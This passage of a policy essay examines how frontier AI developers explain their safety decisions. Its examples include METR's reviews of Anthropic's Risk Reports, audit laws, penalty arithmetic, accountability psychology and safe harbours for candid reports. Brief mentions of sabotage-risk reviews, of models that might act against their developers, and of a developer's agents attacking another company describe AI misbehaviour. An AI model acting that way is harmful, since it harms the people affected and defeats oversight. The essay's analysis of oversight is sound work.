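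Anthropic's November 2026 announcement leaves it unclear whether this rule now applies, because the announcement was about the company's overall pace and future models. On a literal reading, Anthropic may have no model past the threshold and owe no external review. Yet its summary of plans for this threshold includes Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one independent expert party, though a footnote describes the summary as an overview that adds no separate plans. Someone at Anthropic, probably the Responsible Scaling Officer, will have to decide which reading applies, and the policy does not expressly require the company to publish the decision.

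The annual procedural review covers only steps such as publishing a Risk Report on time and sending it to the board. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had explained why a risk was low without checking whether the evidence supported the explanation. METR did check this for the February 2026 Risk Report and found that the evidence did not support the explanation.

### What METR found with non-public access

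METR's earlier reviews were more favourable. In a pilot, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, got further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, METR again used an unredacted version and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

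The February Risk Report did worse. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey could not support such a confident conclusion.

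The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Employees also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, which METR thought could have encouraged lower estimates.

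Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

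One answer out of 16 would probably not have changed the conclusion, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But although Anthropic had given a reason, a number of participants and a clear result, a reader of the public report could not have found out that the result was wrong.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it considered Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

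The review had its own weaknesses as a check. It began on 6 March, and METR didn't publish it until 8 May. Anthropic could ask for redactions and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication, though it did neither. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive information but not block a review.

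Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, as of August, the Trust had still not used its power to request an external review, and that it should do so next time at the latest. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. Anthropic seems to have accepted that review voluntarily, so it could decline the next one unless the mandatory rule applies.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Using a similar process at several companies could also reveal that one developer had left out a risk that the others reported.

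### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Some outside checks will soon take place whether or not developers invite them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California adopted auditing laws in 2026. How many omissions these audits uncover will depend on what auditors may see and what they compare it with. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with that developer's own framework will judge Birch less harshly than Alder, even though their filters are equally weak. If the auditor must also check that every listed decision has an entry, both companies will have to account for the 7%.

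Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a long period, could notice decisions much earlier. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, though both pledges were voluntary.

An evaluator who attends the meeting where Birch's safety officer defines "adequate" doesn't need to reconstruct the decision from a log. But staff could move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and an evaluator who works beside the same people for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. The terms of the arrangement matter because an evaluator whom the company can remove at will, or who needs its permission to publish, will find it hard to report an omission the company wants to hide.

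### Who can act on a weak explanation

Finding a missing report or a bad reason achieves little unless someone can act on it. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against directors, although British investors often tolerated poor explanations while a company performed well. People exposed to AI risks mostly have neither option.

The possible forums differ in what they can see, how well they can judge it and what they can do:

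| Forum | Access | Expertise | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Reports required by law; the EU AI Office can ask for more | Depends on recruiting specialists | Fines and lawsuits, within their legal mandate |
| Boards | Can obtain internal documents | Varies; directors often rely on staff | Can overrule or replace executives |
| Customers | Mostly public documents; large customers may get more in confidence | Good on their own use, usually weaker on catastrophic risk | Can take their business elsewhere |
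| Employees | Often the best, though not for every decision | High in their own field | Can object, resign or report a breach, but seldom decide |
| The public | What developers, journalists and officials publish | A few specialists | Can complain, campaign and vote |

Employees usually know the most about a decision but can't reverse it, while the regulators and boards that can impose consequences may not learn about it in time. Passing information between these groups would help more than asking any one of them to do everything. For example, a developer could let its technical staff send written objections straight to the board, and an outside reviewer could send the regulator a list of decisions for which the developer filed no entry.

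Customers are a limited forum for judging a developer's reasons, because a business that depends on a model can demand reliability and data security but may prefer weaker safeguards against misuse. In the invented entry, Birch rejected a broader filter because it blocked 20% of ordinary biology questions. Many of Birch's customers would have agreed, but the people at risk from a pathogen had no say in the decision.

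Boards have more power, but their directors also have to think about revenue and competitors. Anthropic's Trust has the authority to question a weak explanation, so its decision not to request a review of the August report is a little disappointing.

A forum also needs to decide what it is punishing. It can penalise Birch for a missing entry without judging the filter. It can also send back an entry that omits a condition for reversing the decision, and block the next release until Birch supplies one. A complete but unconvincing reason is harder to deal with. If a regulator punished every judgement it disagreed with, the developer would have little discretion left. The regulator could first demand more evidence or an outside review, and order a stronger safeguard only where the remaining risk was serious.

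Developers should expect a larger penalty for hiding a bad decision than for reporting it. Suppose a developer expects a $1 million penalty if it reports the decision, and the same penalty if investigators discover that it hid it. If investigators discover one hidden decision in four, the expected cost of hiding it is only $250,000. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $4 million before reporting became cheaper. SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation leaves little room for such a difference, although a cover-up could also damage a company's reputation. Better detection would help as much as larger fines. If investigators found half of the hidden decisions, a penalty above $2 million would be enough.

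### Whether developers already answer to anyone

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six systems for governing AI or comparable technology and concludes that voluntary commitments by leading AI developers fail all three parts of Bovens's definition of accountability. He writes, "No forum exists before which labs must justify safety decisions."

This is largely right as a description of voluntary commitments. METR can question Anthropic closely, but mostly because Anthropic lets it. The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar problem. Rost rates the institute's accountability as adequate because it publishes its methods and findings and answers to Parliament. But the institute can't compel a developer to provide a model or stop a release, and nobody has to tell Parliament if a developer refuses access.

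Some officials have legal powers to demand answers from AI developers. The EU's AI Office can question developers about their reasons for proceeding with a model, and the Commission can impose fines. Rost rates accountability under the EU AI Act as strained, partly because member states were slow to appoint authorities, but the Commission itself enforces the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. California's Attorney General has used subpoenas and a lawsuit to demand answers from OpenAI, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

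Rost also presents his ratings as hypotheses, since he made them alone and others might score the same evidence differently. He acknowledges that the voluntary system may score badly because it is voluntary, not because its models are so capable.

A narrower version of his claim is better supported. No outside body has a general right to hear a developer's reasons for each important safety decision before the decision takes effect. The EU's Model Reports are due only when a model goes on the market, and California's summaries of internal use don't have to explain why the developer accepted the risk. Anthropic's November decision about its research threshold was largely outside both rules. Securities regulators can question what the company told investors about that decision, but their job is to protect people who buy the shares.

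## Whether having to explain later changes the decision

People who know they will have to explain a decision later can decide differently because of it. They may look harder for weaknesses in their plan, or drop a bad plan because they expect to be penalized for it. Psychologists have studied for decades how expecting to give reasons affects people's thinking. The effect of expected penalties depends on how likely and how severe they are.

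### Thinking before and after taking a position

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how having to justify oneself affects judgement, asking when it reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. In another review, Hall (2015) cites them for the finding that accountability can both weaken and amplify biases. Hall also lists harmful effects that other researchers found, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

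In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger report an experiment that suggests timing is part of the explanation. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. They promised some participants anonymity and told the others they would have to justify their views to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of those expecting a conversation were told that the other person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and some nothing about the person's views. In each group, some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others afterwards.

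The researchers then scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric got a 1. Someone torn between wanting to punish terrible crimes and not wanting to risk executing an innocent person got a 3. People who worked out how such considerations fitted together scored higher.

| Expected audience | Mean score, thoughts written before taking a position | Mean score, thoughts written afterwards |
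|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote before taking a position and did not know their audience's views thought in the most complex way, apparently because they tried to anticipate objections from several directions. Among people who had already taken a position, those who expected to justify it thought in simpler terms than those who were anonymous, and mostly collected reasons why they were right. Taking a position did not have this effect on the anonymous group, so people seem to have become defensive only when they had both committed to a position and had an audience.

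The effects are modest, since even the best group averaged only about 2 out of 7, and a complex opinion can still be wrong. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when someone unexpectedly demands reasons for an old decision, because all the participants who had to justify a position knew this before they took it. They differed in whether they did their thinking before or after committing themselves.

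A standing duty to explain puts an AI developer in much the same situation. Birch's safety officer knows that a report on the filter will be due. Writing down the reasons before the chief executive approves the release might expose a problem. If the officer writes them three months later, the experiment suggests that the officer will write a defence of the release.

Participants who knew their audience's views could take the easier option of agreeing. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who wrote first averaged about 5.5 when they expected a liberal, 4.4 when they expected a conservative, and 4.8 when they were anonymous. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. A developer that always answers to the same regulator could learn which arguments that regulator likes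 and use them without changing how it makes decisions. Choosing the reviewer at random from a panel would make this harder.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. An AI executive who has promised investors a release date may react the same way to hard questions after the launch. The board would do better to ask those questions while the executive can still change the date without admitting a mistake.

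### Professionals and real workplaces

Most of this evidence comes from students in laboratories. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It reports that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but that these findings do not always carry over to public administration. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) reports that about 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples, and that the effects are consistently larger for students than for professionals.

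To make the setting more realistic, Schillemans adapted one of Tetlock's early experiments, in which students judged a murder suspect. His version was about a bankrupt semi-public organisation whose chief executive might have mismanaged it. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, without taking notes. They then estimated how likely mismanagement was and justified the estimate from memory. He ran the study with 86 students, then 77 regulatory professionals, then 85 judges and other legal professionals.

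Accountability made no difference in the first two samples. Schillemans had told some participants that someone would assess their judgements, but many apparently missed or ignored the notice. He used a stronger form of accountability for the judges and lawyers, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. They recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than colleagues who expected no such meeting, but they were not significantly better at weighing the evidence for and against mismanagement in a connected argument.

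This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and Schillemans strengthened the method after the weaker version had failed. That failure suggests that a safety framework's promise to publish the company's reasons may have as little effect on the staff who make the decisions as that notice had on his participants. Telling a safety officer that she will have to defend a decision in person before three outside experts is more likely to get her attention.

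Better recall would help an AI developer. Birch's officer, for example, might remember that the testers had tried the filter only in English. But many of these decisions involve weighing a risk against lost sales, and Schillemans found no clear improvement in how people weighed evidence.

People at work also answer to several audiences at once. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) studied staff from advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. A safety researcher who will explain a test result to METR in May but to the head of product tomorrow may pay more attention to the head of product.

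Companies also divide the work that one person did in these experiments. At an AI developer, engineers may run the tests, an executive may decide on the release, and lawyers may write the public explanation. The executive may then feel no pressure to think through the objections. A duty to explain is more likely to improve the decision if the executive has to sign the reasons before approving the release and answer questions about them afterwards.

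### Settling the question before or after

Even an executive who thinks carefully has to work out what a word like "adequate" requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when it makes economic sense to settle such questions in advance. Kaplow calls a law a rule if officials decide what it requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and a standard if they decide afterwards, as when a court judges whether someone drove at a reasonable speed. Alder's 5% limit works like a rule and Birch's "adequate" like a standard, although the developers wrote both themselves.

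Working out what level of care is appropriate costs money. A rule-maker does this once, but under a standard people have to do it each time they act, and a reviewer may have to do it again later. Suppose that developing a good rule for filter updates costs $2 million, while interpreting a standard costs $50,000 per decision. If applying the rule costs almost nothing, the rule becomes cheaper after 40 decisions. A developer that updates its filter 300 times a year would spend $15 million a year interpreting the standard, so the rule is a much better choice. But if a question is likely to come up only once, such as whether to suspend an unusual research project, judging it when it arises costs $50,000 instead of $2 million.

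On these costs alone, explanations afterwards suit rare decisions. But Kaplow also considers the effect on conduct. If a rule's requirements are easier to find out, people are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. This matters most when a mistake would be severe. If a rule made a mistaken release just one percentage point less likely, and the mistake would cause $10 billion of harm, the rule would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The rule would therefore be worth its $2 million cost even if the decision came up only once.

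Rare decisions with severe consequences therefore give reasons for both approaches. Their rarity favours explanations afterwards, while their severity favours rules set in advance, provided that somebody knows enough to write good ones. Often nobody knows enough to write good rules for models that might act against their developers' wishes. Even then, a regulator could set the procedure in advance without knowing which test result would be acceptable. For example, it could require that two independent teams test the model and that the developer's critics have a week to respond before the release.

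Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can contain many exceptions, and a standard can be a single word. Some complaints that fixed thresholds are too blunt are therefore about thresholds being too simple, not about their being set in advance. If the danger depends on who is using a model, a developer could set different limits in advance for anonymous users and verified scientists.

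It also matters how hard a mistake is to correct. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* points out that a regulator who waits can learn from what companies do and then set more suitable requirements. But companies that guessed wrong must pay to adjust, so standards are relatively more attractive when adjusting costs little. A developer can update a filter on its own servers within days, but if it has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies other people have downloaded.

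### When a penalty would deter a weak decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a model early, knows its safety reasons are weak and cares only about money. It will hold back if:

**chance of review × chance that the reviewer recognises the weak reason × loss if that happens > gain from proceeding**

Suppose an early release would bring in $50 million. There is a 50% chance that anyone will review the explanation, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of recognising the weakness. If exposure would cost the developer $200 million in penalties and lost business, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 million, or $30 million. The developer goes ahead because this is less than the $50 million gain, even though exposure would cost four times that gain.

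| Invented case | Chance of review | Chance of recognition | Loss | Expected loss | Decision, if the gain is $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 | 0.3 | $200 million | $30 million | Proceed |
| Someone reviews every explanation | 1 | 0.3 | $200 million | $60 million | Hold back |
| Better-informed reviewers | 0.5 | 0.6 | $200 million | $60 million | Hold back |
| One maximum SB 53 penalty | 0.5 | 0.3 | $1 million | $150,000 | Proceed |
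| One maximum SB 53 penalty, certain to apply | 1 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | Proceed |

Under SB 53's maximum penalty, the expected loss is 0.3% of the gain. At the same odds, it would take 334 separate violations to make proceeding unprofitable. Even these figures overstate the penalty's effect, because SB 53 does not penalise a weak reason as such, and Birch's 7% may not violate its framework.

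The EU's maximum fine comes much closer to outweighing a gain of €50 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit is €300 million, so the same odds give an expected loss of €45 million. A slightly higher chance of detection would make the expected loss larger than the gain. But this assumes that the Commission would always impose the maximum, and that the weak decision breached the AI Act.

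The power to delay a release could deter developers more than a fine would. If each week of delay costs a developer $100 million, a four-week suspension costs $400 million. At the starting odds of 15%, the expected loss is $60 million. A suspension also gives the developer time to fix the problem, which a fine does not.

Reviewers can also reject good reasons by mistake. If they do so 10% of the time, a developer with a sound explanation still faces an expected loss of $10 million, and might give up a justified release that would have earned only $8 million. A developer choosing between a hasty release and a careful one would have to explain either one, so choosing the hasty release adds only $20 million to its expected loss. Better-informed reviewers reject fewer good reasons and accept fewer bad ones, whereas a higher penalty also increases the developer's loss from each wrongful rejection.

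People also respond to pressures that are hard to put a dollar value on. Schillemans and Aleksovska studied accountability without punishment in an experiment with administrative leaders in Denmark. They found that external motivation and the leaders' relationship with the people questioning them together explained the leaders' decisions. An AI executive who expects to meet the same evaluators every month may want to keep their respect, which could make voluntary reviews more effective than the formula implies. But this is weak protection when an early release is worth $50 million.

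### How long a decision goes unexplained

Anthropic's Risk Reports can be up to six months apart, with a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a developer always uses both limits in full and explains only the decisions made by the coverage date. A decision made just before that date becomes public after one month, while one made just after it becomes public in the next report, after seven months. If decisions are spread evenly over the year, the average wait is four months. With reports every three months, the wait would range from one to four months and average two and a half.

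Readers then need time to check the reasons. METR took about two months to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. If every review took that long and began on publication, outsiders would get a verdict six months after a decision on average and nine months after it at most, by which time the developer may have released another model.

If a developer publishes its reasons at release, the public can respond on the first day customers use the model. This is a large improvement for decisions about the release itself, but it does less for earlier decisions. If a company starts using a model internally in January and releases it in August, an explanation at release comes seven months after the decision on internal use, as late as the slowest periodic report. Developers therefore need a separate deadline for explaining decisions on internal use.

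The delay matters more when harm done in the meantime cannot be undone. If a new filter wrongly blocks ordinary biology questions, customers lose time and money, but the developer can correct the filter and refund them. If the filter lets someone obtain usable instructions for a biological weapon, the developer cannot take them back. Suppose a weak filter creates a 0.5% chance of this each month. The risk is then about 2% over four months and 3.4% over seven. If critics saw the developer's reasons at release and got the filter fixed within two weeks, the risk would be about 0.25%. To avoid the risk altogether, someone would have to find the weakness before release.

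Penalties also deter less when the harm is enormous, because a company can't pay more than it has and so wouldn't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. A good explanation seven months later does little for the people harmed, although it may help other developers avoid the same mistake.

Irreversible decisions may also produce the worst explanations. Tetlock told Beck that people can respond more perversely when they are accountable for something they can't change, and linked this to research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A developer that has published a model's weights can't undo the release, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that the release was safe.

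### Why lawyers may prefer an empty explanation

An honest explanation can itself cause losses. Suppose the executive who left a promised logging system broken from March to June worked at Birch. Birch might state in a candid report that the executive learned of the failure on 10 March and postponed the repair to avoid delaying the release. A lawyer might instead suggest writing, "Birch identified intermittent limitations in certain monitoring systems and has since strengthened them." Both statements could be true, but the candid one gives an opponent the date, the broken commitment and the motive.

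SB 53's good-faith exception would not solve this problem, because it covers honest mistakes in a statement but not the broken commitment that the statement describes. The ban on misleading statements discourages outright lies, but a carefully vague statement may not violate it.

The size of the risk depends on who can use the explanation. Suppose there is again a 50% chance of a review, and the reviewer would impose a $1 million penalty 90% of the time after a candid report but only 20% of the time after a vague one. The expected cost is $450,000 for candour and $100,000 for vagueness, a difference a large developer could easily afford. If investors or injured people could also sue for $200 million at the same odds, that would add $90 million to the expected cost of candour and $20 million to that of vagueness. The company's lawyers would then have good reason to object to a candid report,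 because it would cost an extra $70 million.

Vague wording also weakens deterrence, because a reviewer is less likely to recognise a weak reason and the developer risks less by acting on one. A regulator that raises penalties without checking the quality of explanations may get vaguer reports without getting better decisions.

OpenAI took this kind of risk when it disclosed its reading of the internal-use clause with GPT-5.3-Codex, and critics used the disclosure against it within a week. If regulators want more disclosures like this, they need to ensure that developers suffer less for being honest than for staying silent, without letting disclosure excuse ignoring safety commitments.

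### Protecting honest reports

A **safe harbour** shields a company from a penalty if it meets certain conditions. California could, for instance, waive the fine for an accidental lapse if the developer reported it within ten days of discovery, gave a full account and fixed the problem. Birch's engineers would then have a reason to report the logging failure in March. The executive who left the logging broken until June should not be protected, because that was a deliberate choice. If the safe harbour covered deliberate deviations, a developer could break any promise and avoid the fine by writing a report.

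Disputes about unclear wording need a different arrangement. A developer could send its reading of a clause to the regulator before the release and be safe from penalties if it followed the answer. This would settle the dispute while the developer could still change its decision. OpenAI could have used such a procedure for its clause on internal use. The regulator would need to answer quickly, perhaps within two weeks, or developers would have a strong reason to avoid asking.

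A safe harbour that covers only SB 53 might make little difference, because it would save the developer $1 million per violation but leave it exposed to much larger lawsuits under other laws. A safe harbour against all lawsuits, however, would take compensation away from people the company had harmed. One compromise would be to stop opponents from using the report itself as evidence of fault, while still letting them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The developer would still bear some risk, since opponents could use the report to work out where to look for that evidence.

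**Confidential filing**, which California and New York already use for summaries of internal risk, partly solves the same problem because it gives private litigants less material. But a developer still has reason to be careful about what it admits if the office that reads the report can pass it to the Attorney General. The state could limit these referrals to serious or deliberate breaches, so developers would know which admissions were safe.

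Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If it receives 40 weak explanations and questions none of them, the public will not find out. The regulator could publish an index showing the date and type of each decision and whether it asked for more evidence. The index would reveal very little to an attacker but would let journalists ask why the regulator questioned none of the 40 explanations.

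**Recording the reasons now and publishing them later** fits the psychological evidence best. Birch's safety officer would write the entry on 20 March, the day before the chief executive approved the release. Birch would then give the entry to an outside auditor or publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match the text if anyone altered it. A year later Birch would publish the entry, and readers could check that it had not been changed.

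This would stop Birch from improving its reasons with hindsight. When a researcher showed in May that successful prompts could be reused, Birch could not claim that nobody had raised the possibility, because the March entry would record that two advisers had warned about it. Critics would find it equally hard to blame Birch for ignoring evidence that nobody had in March. An auditor would need to check that Birch filed only one entry for each decision. Otherwise Birch could prepare a cautious version and a confident one, and later publish whichever looked better.

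The method doesn't remove the legal risk, because a court could still order Birch to hand over the entry. Staff who know this may discuss the most awkward points in person and leave them out of the entry. Publishing the entry after a year is also slower than issuing a Risk Report, so a regulator or auditor should be able to read the entry as soon as Birch files it. For a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, they need to read the entry before the release and have the power to delay the release.
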